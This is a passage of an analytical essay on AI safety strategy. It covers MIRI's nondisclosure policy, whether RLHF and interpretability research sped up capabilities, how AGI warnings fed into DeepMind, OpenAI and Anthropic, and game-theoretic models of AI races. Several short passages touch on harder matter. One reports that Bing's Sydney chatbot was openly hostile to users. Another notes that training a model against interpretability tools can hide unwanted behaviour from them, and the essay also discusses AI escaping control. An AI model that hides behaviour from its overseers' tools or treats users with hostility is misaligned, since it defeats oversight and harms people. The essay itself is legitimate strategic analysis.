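Some AGI researchers took the opposite view from the institute. In *Open Source AI*, Hibbard argued that the designers of a superhuman AI would be making decisions for everyone, whether they liked it or not, and would be strongly tempted to serve themselves. He wanted them to publish their designs so that the public could watch them. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly. Without a proof, he thought the next best thing was for as many clever people as possible to look for flaws. Even a proof might contain mistakes, which other mathematicians could find most easily if it were public.

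Hibbard admitted that malicious or incompetent people might use an open design to build a harmful AI. He answered that good developers would have to build their own AIs first and use them to stop the harmful ones. He expected this to work because AI would progress gradually to the human level, and years or decades might then pass before any explosive increase in intelligence. If a hard takeoff came soon after the first AGI, the good developers might have no time to respond.

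His reply to the comparison with nuclear secrets doesn't depend on a slow takeoff. An elite that controls nuclear weapons has good reasons not to use them, because using them destroys wealth and legitimacy, but it could use a powerful AI to become richer and to stop anyone else from building one. So even perfect secrecy could end in disaster if the wrong people controlled the AI.

Hibbard's only evidence was his own experience. He released the 3-D visualisation program Vis5D as open source in 1989, and none of his fears about doing so came true. He called this anecdotal, and a misused visualisation program could have done little damage anyway.

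Goertzel put the same view into practice with OpenCog. Openness suited his experimental approach to AGI ethics because other people could repeat and criticise his experiments. The Singularity Institute had helped pay for OpenCog, yet only about three years later its staff were calling such knowledge dangerous to publish.

On LessWrong, supporters of secrecy pointed out that a careful project that publishes its ideas helps careless projects, which may share nothing in return. Supporters of openness replied that careful projects recognise each other and start working together by sharing. Neither argument shows how openness affects a race between developers, which Bostrom later analysed.

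### Nondisclosed by default

MIRI made its caution a formal policy in November 2018. Soares announced that most results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first prominent AI research organisation to stop openly publishing all of its findings. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, thought the experiment would at least produce some data about the consequences.

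Several of MIRI's reasons had little to do with rivals. It was in a hurry, and Soares thought that explaining or defending unfinished ideas to outsiders slowed the research. He described the work as "deconfusion", meaning learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He compared it to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which held hundreds of pages of intuitions about electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later reduced to a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for the equations, and Soares thought machine learning researchers could likewise wait for a finished theory of alignment. He also saw plenty of other people doing outreach in the meantime.

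Soares reported that he and his colleagues flinched away from new ideas when they hadn't yet worked out whether those ideas might help someone build AGI. Researchers said they could think more freely and take their brainstorming further at MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. MIRI's new policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and check it for danger only if they wanted to publish it. Soares considered this an improvement even where the fear turned out to be silly.

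Fear of helping someone build a dangerous AI led MIRI to spend almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Anna Salamon, by then a member of MIRI's board, said the theory had "no practical engineering at all".

The claim about freer thinking is plausible. David Manheim, commenting on Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*, described a similar burden in biosecurity, where people avoid discussing some of their defensive work in case it gives somebody ideas. He said that separating what they think from what they say has a real downside. But MIRI's evidence was its own researchers' reports of how they felt, and a retreat may help people think for other reasons. Two years later, MIRI noted that small research retreats seemed unusually productive and attributed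 much of this to their novelty and short length.

Delay also let MIRI decide later who would see each result. It could publish one result and share another only with a closed safety group it trusted. Soares admitted that waiting left other people less time to build on a result and made them more likely to waste effort finding it independently.

### What secrecy cost MIRI

Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and persuade donors that the work deserved support. He also expected social and administrative burdens. Researchers elsewhere would miss ideas that could have helped them, but this worried him less, because most people who read MIRI's papers seemed to misunderstand their point. He expected to offset some of the damage to recruitment but to bear most of the other drawbacks in full.

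These drawbacks appeared quickly. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris, who conducted most of MIRI's technical interviews for engineers, invited questions from the public but warned that there were many about his own research he couldn't answer. In the comments on Bensinger's post, one doctoral student feared spending a dissertation rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Another commenter worried that young people who might join MIRI in five years would arrive less prepared if they couldn't read its current work.

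MIRI did allow exceptions. When Evan Hubinger joined after an internship at OpenAI, MIRI agreed that his research would be public by default. He was studying how to align systems made with ordinary machine learning, and he thought this needed the whole field's help. He still planned to check for possible harm before publishing. A defender of the policy replied that it was meant to protect researchers from pressure to publish too early, and that work should be public if everyone on the project thought it obviously should be.

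MIRI started the secret programme in 2017 to find a new foundation for AI that would be easier to understand than gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks through many small adjustments. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong.

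He did not mention secrecy as a possible cause, but one of his researchers, Abram Demski, later did. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and that he thought this slowed the research significantly. People at MIRI had always had an idea that "something would happen" if they found something good enough, but he never learned what. By the time he wrote this, MIRI had closed his team and turned to policy and public communication, the change described in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

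Demski's impression contradicts Soares's prediction that the policy would speed up research. Neither could compare MIRI with an open version of itself, and ambitious research often fails when it is done openly too. But a project that largely failed probably had little for a rival to steal, so MIRI seems to have had the drawbacks of secrecy and few of the benefits.

### When does release pay?

A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. Suppose a safety method would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if a rival adopted it. It also contains something useful for building AGI, which would add 0.5 points to the risk if anyone used it, and there is a 50% chance that someone would. These numbers are invented. If *a* is the chance that the rival adopts the method, the expected cut in risk from releasing it is:

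2*a* − (0.5 × 0.5) = 2*a* − 0.25

Release lowers the risk only when *a*, the chance of adoption, is above 12.5%. (Fox and Sotala's numbers happen to give the same figure for a different comparison.) With a 5% chance of adoption, release raises the risk by 0.15 points, and with a 30% chance it lowers the risk by 0.35 points.

The less hope someone has of persuading rivals to adopt a safety method, the better secrecy looks. Yudkowsky's position in 2013 is therefore more coherent than it first appears, since he doubted that rivals could be persuaded and also feared spillover. Making a method easier to adopt, for example by fitting it to the rival's system, also makes it safer to publish.

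Secrecy prevents less harm if other people would find the dangerous part anyway. If there is a 60% chance of that, keeping quiet prevents only 40% of the harm, and the required chance of adoption falls from 12.5% to 5%. But if they would be equally likely to find the safety benefit themselves, publishing also achieves less, and the required chance returns to 12.5%.

The calculation also treats adoption and misuse as unrelated. If only people who adopt the whole method use the dangerous part, release cuts the risk by 2*a* − 0.5*a*, or 1.5*a*, which is positive for any chance of adoption above zero. On these numbers, the case for secrecy depends on people using the dangerous part without adopting the rest.

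*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) generalizes this to a fund that pays for safety research. Some of the research also advances capabilities, and the paper calculates a limit that this leakage must stay below. The limit is higher if the fund's projects produce more safety per unit of leakage, and lower if more safety work remains to be done.

The model also implies that a given amount of leakage is less dangerous when deployment is far away, because more time is left to make up for it. Soares worried about leakage more in that case, because an idea would have more time to grow into a capability.

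The proposed fund would measure how closely each project's results track general AI ability, and would refuse to pay for projects above a limit. This test could work for a finished method that someone can try out, but it would not have identified probability theory, whose usefulness for AI took two centuries to appear.

### Did learning from human feedback speed up AI?

The best-documented dispute over whether a safety method also advanced AI capabilities is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people mark which of a model's answers they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and its predictions become the reward for training the first. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he thought more ambitious safety methods would need the same ingredients. OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, which reached about 100 million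 monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He argued that safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so their accidental contributions should also be small. He also argued that other developers would have found RLHF as they came to need it. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had sped up the arrival of powerful AI by a few days.

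Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that OpenAI had also improved the underlying model, put it in a convenient chat window and opened it to everyone. Many people hadn't realised how good language models already were, and he thought they would have found out soon anyway. He also compared two OpenAI models released before ChatGPT, one trained on answers that people had approved and the other with RLHF, and considered the difference between them real but modest.

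Much of the disagreement was about the size of the AI industry. Habryka put total investment for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted this and estimated that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT brought AGI one to four weeks closer. Habryka thought the effect was larger, because this money went more directly toward AGI than most AI spending and because ChatGPT might have made the race between developers much worse.

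While they were still arguing, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that was openly hostile to some users. Habryka relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and he called the result "economically unviable". If the guess was right, RLHF made the difference between a product people would pay for and one they wouldn't. But this was evidence from a single product, and he admitted that Microsoft might be able to fix it with more of the ordinary training.

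The two men differed by a few weeks on timing and had a larger disagreement about the race, which neither could measure. Another commenter argued that if other people would have invented RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did no good either. Christiano answered that most of science is making things happen sooner, which is true, but it applies to the harm as much as to the benefit.

RLHF resembles the case in the calculation above where a widely adopted method also increases capability. Developers adopted it largely because it made their products better. MIRI never achieved wide adoption for any of its methods. Whether RLHF's adoption was worth the added capability depends on how much safety it provides.

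### Methods that work for the wrong people

A safety method can also be dangerous without making AI more capable, because a method that makes a system do what its operator wants will also work for a malicious operator. *Misalignment or misuse?*, a 2025 philosophy paper, argues that many alignment techniques increase the risk of catastrophic misuse in this way. It recommends that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of whether the technique would help irresponsible or malicious people. It also suggests looking for methods that prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone such fine control over the AI.

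*Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) makes a similar complaint about censorship, but opposes stopping alignment research because badly aligned models already harm people and the danger grows as AI systems act with less supervision. Both papers weigh misuse against the danger of an AI that nobody controls. Someone deciding what to share would therefore also need to ask who will operate the AI, a question that MIRI's two analogies from mathematics leave out.

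### Should researchers publish interpretability work?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network and why. In 2013, Amodei said that the whole disagreement about Friendly AI depended on this kind of transparency. By 2023, interpretability was a popular branch of safety research, and some of its researchers wondered whether they should publish at all.

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, found that interpretability research had so far done very little to advance AI capabilities. They knew of only two capabilities papers that credited interpretability as a main motivation, and both drew on Anthropic's work on "induction heads", small mechanisms that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. But they thought the tools might still have been too weak to help anyone. They expected better tools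 to be more useful for both safety and capabilities, so the small effect so far was a poor guide to the future. They recommended showing the riskiest work to a small trusted group first and publishing the rest widely.

One commenter thought the safe and dangerous uses of an idea could not be separated, just as quantum mechanics has no separate branches for reactors and bombs. If people understood a game-playing network like AlphaGo well enough to rewrite it by hand as an ordinary program, they would probably also know how to build a better one.

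Soares wanted a large interpretability community that shared its results internally, kept them from the rest of the world and promised not to use them to build stronger AI. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he said he mostly wanted to keep it acceptable to say that a tradeoff exists. Nobody explained how to run such a community. James Payor, who also thought researchers published too much, was asked how sharing within a trusted cluster would work across several organisations. He said that, without better ideas, he mostly meant keeping the work inside one research group.

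Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, opposed this much secrecy. He thought researchers should usually work on something else if publishing their results would do harm. He also told newcomers to stop worrying, since a first project without a mentor was unlikely to produce good research, let alone a dangerous breakthrough.

Another argument for openness was that interpretability consists largely of tools, which improve when thousands of people use them and report problems. Its proponent was willing to accept AI capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their models. MIRI's comparison with Faraday doesn't fit this kind of research, because there may be no final set of equations to wait for.

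Since then the evidence for spillover has become stronger. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts says that studying attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate words to each other, has led to "numerous fundamental improvements" to models. Potts counts this in the field's favour and wants more methods that lead from analysis to improvement, but Soares would see the same improvements as a reason for caution.

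In February 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire announced that it would use its tools to shape how models learn. Goodfire's *Intentional design* describes the aim as controlling what a model learns from each piece of training data. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* reports that Goodfire raised $150 million at the same time, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Investors apparently expect work on understanding neural networks to be profitable.

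Some safety researchers objected that using interpretability tools in training could ruin the tools. In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a commenter argued that if developers train a model against an interpretability tool, the unwanted behaviour moves into the parts that the tool can't read. Developers would then get a more useful model but lose their means of checking it. This is worse than ordinary spillover because the safety benefit shrinks as the capability grows. Goodfire replies that its method works with the training process instead of against it.

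One critic believed Goodfire when it said it didn't expect its techniques to be used to train the most advanced models, but couldn't see how else the company would profit. Interpretability now looks more like a general-purpose tool for building AI, as probability theory is, than it did in 2023, but nobody has yet shown that it sped up the development of a leading model.

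## Did warnings about AGI encourage people to build it?

Warnings about AGI contain almost nothing an engineer could use, so they carry little risk of capability spillover, but they might make people want to build AGI. To argue that AGI could wipe out humanity, the Singularity Institute had to argue that AGI was possible and would be more powerful than any earlier technology. Someone who accepted this but thought the danger was manageable would have learned mainly that AGI was worth building.

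A person can also start building AGI because they take the danger seriously. If the first AGI project will probably decide the outcome for everyone, and a careless company is ahead, overtaking that company can look responsible. This reasoning also assumes that nobody can stop AGI altogether.

In emails that he and Tallinn published in 2011, Karnofsky wrote that the owner of an AGI that only answers questions could use it to develop superweapons and take over the world. He thought that turning it on a day before anyone else would be "a decisive advantage". He added that a greedy owner who knew the institute's arguments would be especially unwilling to let the machine rewrite itself freely. So a warning might make an ambitious person keener to own an AGI and also more careful with it.

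### Early worries

Amodei, who later co-founded an AI company, raised a related concern on the phone call that preceded those emails. Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that the bomb might look very different from what they imagined, and that "the actions we associate with defusing the bomb" might be the ones most likely to set it off. He wasn't predicting that warnings would inspire new AI companies.

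In mid-2011 the anonymous LessWrong post *Self-improving AGI* asked whether people should keep talking openly about the danger. It said such talk was harmless while outsiders considered AGI science fiction. Once they believed in it, the warnings might turn them against anyone trying to build one, including the builders of a Friendly AI, rather than encourage them to build it. The post recommended a "semi-covert international effort", similar to the physics laboratory CERN, that would pretend its machine was only about as clever as a person.

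Some commenters thought public hostility would be useful because frightened opponents would slow down careless projects. Another said that people who might otherwise build an AGI with arbitrary goals would hear about the danger and reconsider, and saw no downside. The discussion was mostly about angry voters and secret laboratories, and hardly mentioned readers who might be inspired to start an AGI company.

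By 2012, Vicarious, a startup trying to build AGI, had raised $15 million from the investors Good Ventures and Founders Fund. Another LessWrong post, *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* (2012), imagined that this would lead to $450 million in similar projects over ten years, enough to pay for about 1,500 person-years of basic AGI research. Its author was "very scared" that investors would see AGI's potential and ignore the danger. Someone on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, had already predicted that whoever got AGI right would own the first two-trillion-dollar company.

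One reply estimated that perhaps 10,000 researchers in AI-related fields would do 100,000 person-years of work over the same decade, and that the new projects would add 1.5% to that. If their work was worth the same as everybody else's, ten years of progress would arrive about eight weeks early. The commenter allowed that private AGI projects might be more productive than academic ones, but doubted that they could be a hundred times more so. The estimate is a useful check on the panic, but it treats all AI research as interchangeable, and a few small teams turned out to matter far more than their headcount would suggest.

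Founders Fund was Thiel's firm, and Good Ventures worked closely with GiveWell, so both investors were near the centre of the safety debate. This doesn't show that they invested because of the warnings, but hearing the warnings evidently hadn't put them off. Several commenters still wanted more warnings. One suggested that volunteers in business suits, covered in happy-face stickers, should ask strangers whether they had seen a robot trying to make them happy.

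### DeepMind

According to DeepMind's history, Hassabis used the institute's 2010 Singularity Summit to reach Thiel. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) reports that he then talked about chess at a party at Thiel's house, particularly how the bishop and the knight have the same value but different strengths. Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor.

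The conference clearly helped DeepMind get funded, but that doesn't show that a warning helped. It brought together rich people who were interested in powerful AI for various reasons. Forbes (2009) reported from the previous year's Summit that Thiel called the Singularity the most important economic, political and technological question. Two hedge fund managers had flown in from London for the weekend. They might have come even if the conference had never mentioned danger.

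DeepMind's founders also had their own reasons to build AGI. Legg had worked on AGI for Goertzel years earlier. Hassabis wanted to make discoveries on the scale of Newton's and Einstein's, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", although he shared its assumption that a single project would be the safest way to build AGI. He imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to build it.

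Tallinn is a better example of a warning that led to investment. He told Karnofsky that the institute was the first group to alert him to the problem, and he later invested in DeepMind. He corrected a LessWrong post, *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, that gave him too much credit. His fund had missed the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company, so DeepMind would probably have managed without his money.

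Thiel's money is harder to dismiss because so few investors wanted to fund AGI in 2010. But according to the review, he had stopped investing in DeepMind by late 2012, partly because he found it too mainstream. Google bought the company in early 2014, after Facebook had offered more. If Hassabis had never met Thiel, he might have waited two to four years for the same kind of money. The Summit could therefore have sped up DeepMind by roughly that much at most. The effect on the whole field would have been smaller, since Google and Facebook were hiring neural network researchers anyway.

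### OpenAI

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails between OpenAI's founders, many of which became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a Manhattan Project for AI.

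A month later Altman suggested that the new laboratory's mission be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Musk agreed. In November Altman planned to have the bylaws require board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

OpenAI's founders were afraid of Google and DeepMind, which Google owned. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, said Musk feared that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might create "an AGI dictatorship", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

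Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI existed because Larry Page of Google had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He dated the conversation to 2015. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted him as saying that Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that "There was no counterbalance." Altman testified in May that the founders felt no single person should control AGI (OPB, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*).

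Both men had good reasons to say this to a jury. OpenAI's lawyer suggested that Musk's worries about safety grew "whenever someone else had the wheel", as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) put it, and PBS reported that Musk admitted he had at first wanted a majority stake. ABC News reported that the judge told the lawyers the trial was not about the safety risks of AI. The story about Page can't be the whole explanation, because Musk had already tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014, supposedly to safeguard it for humanity.

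The emails are better evidence, since Altman and Musk wrote them before they fell out. Altman was asking a very rich man for help, so he may have chosen the argument most likely to persuade him. But the argument worked, and it depended on Musk already believing that AGI was coming and that the wrong owner would be a disaster. Without that belief, it is hard to see why he would have promised that November to cover any shortfall in a billion-dollar commitment.

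OpenAI, a competitor to DeepMind, also grew partly out of DeepMind's attempt to share its safety plans. Hassabis wanted outside oversight, and DeepMind held a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman. By Mallaby's account, which gives Hassabis's side of the story, the two men learned DeepMind's plans and betrayed Hassabis by using that knowledge to back OpenAI.

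### Which part of the warning did they hear?

A week after OpenAI announced itself, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to work out in *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander 2015) why people who knew about AI risk would create it. He wrote that Musk, Altman and Thiel were all involved and that he knew they had read Bostrom. An interviewer had asked Musk and Altman whether giving everyone AI would help a "Dr. Evil", and Altman had answered that many AIs in many hands would restrain the occasional bad actor. Alexander thought this missed the point, because he would consider it a victory if anyone at all, even Dr. Evil, could control the first superintelligence.

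Alexander had noticed that the warning makes two claims, that AGI will give enormous power to whoever controls it and that its makers may be unable to control it at all. Someone who worries mainly about the wrong person having AGI can help by building it first or distributing it widely. But if nobody can control it, a well-meaning builder is nearly as dangerous as a malicious one. OpenAI's founders also talked about safety, but their 2015 emails were much more specific about Google than about how an AGI might escape control.

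In January 2016 someone sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay, and Musk forwarded it to OpenAI's other founders. Sutskever replied within the hour, accurately summarizing its argument that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps unscrupulous people build unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied, "Yup." Nobody in the exchange suggested not building AGI.

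### Altman's remark

On 3 February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He said Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

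*Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) raised the possibility that Altman was trolling when he said Yudkowsky had done the most to bring about AGI. Yudkowsky had said on a podcast that after OpenAI's creation he cried by himself late at night, because this was what humanity had chosen to do. Altman also had a reason to make the claim sincerely, because crediting the best-known opponent of AGI made OpenAI's own part look smaller.

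His claim about DeepMind is the easiest to check and is partly true, since the institute's conference led Hassabis to Thiel. The claim about OpenAI has less evidence. None of the 2015 emails in the archive mentions Yudkowsky. He may have influenced the founders through Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) brought many of the institute's arguments to a much larger audience, and Altman presumably knew his own reasons best. But "critical" implies that OpenAI wouldn't exist without Yudkowsky, and Altman offered no evidence for that. The claim about getting people interested fits Tallinn but not Legg, who was working on AGI before the institute had much of a following.

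"More than anyone else" is very hard to believe. The researchers who made large neural networks work and the companies that paid for the computers have a much stronger claim.

### Anthropic

Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and helped lead the development of its GPT-2 and GPT-3 language models. He and several colleagues left in late 2020, largely because they disagreed with the company's direction and wanted more emphasis on safety. They founded Anthropic in 2021, and Tallinn led its first big funding round, of $124 million. Since hearing the institute's warning, he had now invested in two of the three companies most associated with AGI.

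Anthropic's founders were already building some of the most capable AI in the world, so they did not need warnings to interest them in it. If they had worried less about safety, they would probably have stayed at OpenAI and built similar models there. Instead, their worries led them to leave and start a second leading laboratory. Whether this sped up AI development depends on how much each company hurried because of the other.

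The release of ChatGPT is one good example of hurrying. By 2022 Anthropic had built a similar chatbot but had not released it. OpenAI then heard a false rumour that Anthropic was about to do so and, according to the LessWrong review's summary of Mallaby's account, rushed out ChatGPT in response. Mallaby thinks the incentives for gradual progress "crumbled" once consumers had embraced ChatGPT. Five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime".

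Anthropic was cautious, but this achieved little because a rumour was enough to prompt OpenAI to act. OpenAI was trying to discourage competitors at the time. In an October 2022 email that became a trial exhibit and was quoted by Willison, Altman told OpenAI's board that the company's approach to releasing models "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". ChatGPT had the opposite effect, as investors put billions of dollars into new AI companies over the following year.

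### Would they have built it anyway?

The case that warnings did harm is strongest if each of these companies led to the next. The institute helped DeepMind find its first major investor. Google then bought DeepMind, which frightened Musk and Altman into founding OpenAI. Safety-minded staff left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and a rumour about Anthropic led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner. At nearly every step, someone who thought AGI was dangerous added to the competition to build it. OpenAI matters most because, according to the review, DeepMind underestimated around 2019 how much could be gained just by making models larger, while OpenAI recognised the potential and acted on it. Without OpenAI, today's chatbots might therefore have arrived noticeably later.

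But much AI development happened outside this chain. Google had its own neural network researchers and invented the transformer. The pay at Google and Facebook also shows that both companies already considered AI valuable. When Brockman was recruiting for OpenAI in February 2016, he reported that Facebook was paying one candidate $800,000 a year and that Google was paying another candidate $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock.

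Scientists also wanted to build AGI for its own sake. Bostrom once asked the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton why he continued his research if he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". That attraction didn't depend on warnings about AI.

If people would have built AGI anyway, warnings could still have done good by changing who built it. Achiam (2023), an OpenAI researcher, argued this about Altman. In 2019, Achiam had strongly opposed commercialising AI because of how the incentives might affect the company. Four years later, he judged Altman far from perfect on safety but better than the likely alternatives by "a huge margin". He disclosed that he stood to gain financially from OpenAI, and nobody can observe how the alternative chief executives he had in mind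 would have run it.

The founders' attempts to restrain their companies went badly. DeepMind made safety a formal condition of its sale to Google, but Hassabis told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026). He said the race with China made it hard to slow down alone. The Wire, reviewing the same book, lists DeepMind's independent review panel for its health work and OpenAI's non-profit board among the failed governance experiments. The founders did hire safety researchers and fund their work, which people who dismissed the danger might not have done.

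Whether warnings did more good than harm depends heavily on how much a developer that takes the danger seriously can reduce the risk while competing with others. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose warnings brought AGI forward by one year, and each year of lost preparation adds 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose they also made the leading developer 30 percentage points more likely to take the danger seriously. If such a developer cuts the risk by 5 points, the expected benefit is 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 points, which outweighs the 1 point of added risk. If competition limits the cut to 2 points, the benefit is only 0.6 points, and the warnings did more harm than good. The two effects balance at a cut of about 3.3 points.

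Nobody knows the real figures, and a year is probably too high an estimate for the institute's warnings alone. Its conference brought DeepMind some early money, but large companies were offering plenty by 2014. OpenAI is the more serious case, because fear of a dangerous AGI in the wrong hands was a large part of why Musk funded it. Altman's premise that nobody could stop AI, which he gave one sentence in the email that led to OpenAI, mattered as much as that fear. The LessWrong reviewer doubts the premise, and points out that countries have agreed to limit nuclear weapons despite being more hostile to each other than America and China are now.

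## Does sharing safety knowledge make a race safer?

Sharing a safety method may not make the race safer, even if a rival adopts it and it contains nothing useful for building AGI. The rival may use the method to build a more powerful system at the same level of risk, or the two projects may be so close that neither will risk spending time on safety. Researchers study these effects with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose. Most of their models are about safety methods, though a recent one is about warnings.

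*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled such a race in the same month that Karnofsky and his friends met MIRI to argue about strategy. Shulman worked on the paper as a MIRI research fellow, according to MIRI's *New Paper*.

### A race between teams that can skimp on safety

In the 2013 model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

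A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Chance decides each team's capability, which can be anything from 0 to a maximum called *μ*. When *μ* is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. Each team then picks the safety level that suits it best, given what it expects the others to do. With *μ* = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

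| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous, and Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could reduce it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging. Extra teams usually add danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With the importance of skill at *μ* = 10 and enmity at *e* = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

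A newer model also finds that more competitors make a race more dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives. Above a certain number of firms, they all race even though each expects AGI's arrival to leave it worse off. This is a reason to worry about any sharing that brings new developers into the race.

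In the 2013 model, teams that know more about capabilities often take more risks. A team that doesn't know where it stands expects to gain little by cutting corners on safety, since it may already be far ahead or too far behind to catch up. But if two teams learn that they are almost level, a small cut in safety can decide the race, and each expects the other to make it. The paper calls this a "curse of too much information".

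The curse also has exceptions. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's. The curse concerns information about the teams' capabilities, so it is not an argument for keeping safety methods secret.

### How much safety a lead can buy

The case where both teams know each other's capability is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the laggard has to set its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most about *s* − Δ to the laggard. If it loses, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the laggard values that at 1 − *e*, so losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard therefore stays behind as long as

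*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses as much safety as it can without losing the race, which is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, its safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* falls to 0.5, its safety doubles to 0.4. With no lead, it takes no precautions and disaster is certain.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that one unit of safety always costs one unit of speed. A better safety method would change that cost, so the question of sharing needs a small extension, which is not in their paper. Let one unit of safety cost *k* units of speed. The laggard then has to set its safety below *s* − Δ/*k* to win, and the same comparison as before gives the leader's safety as

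*s* = Δ/(*k* × *e*), again with a maximum of 1.

A shared method that halves *k* doubles the leader's safety if the lead stays the same. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, safety rises from 0.2 to 0.4. But if sharing the method also halves the lead, to 0.1, safety stays at 0.2. The lead could shrink if the method helps the laggard build a more capable AI, or if the leader has to reveal a lot about its own system to explain the method. Sharing makes the race safer only if it reduces *k* by a larger percentage than it reduces the lead.

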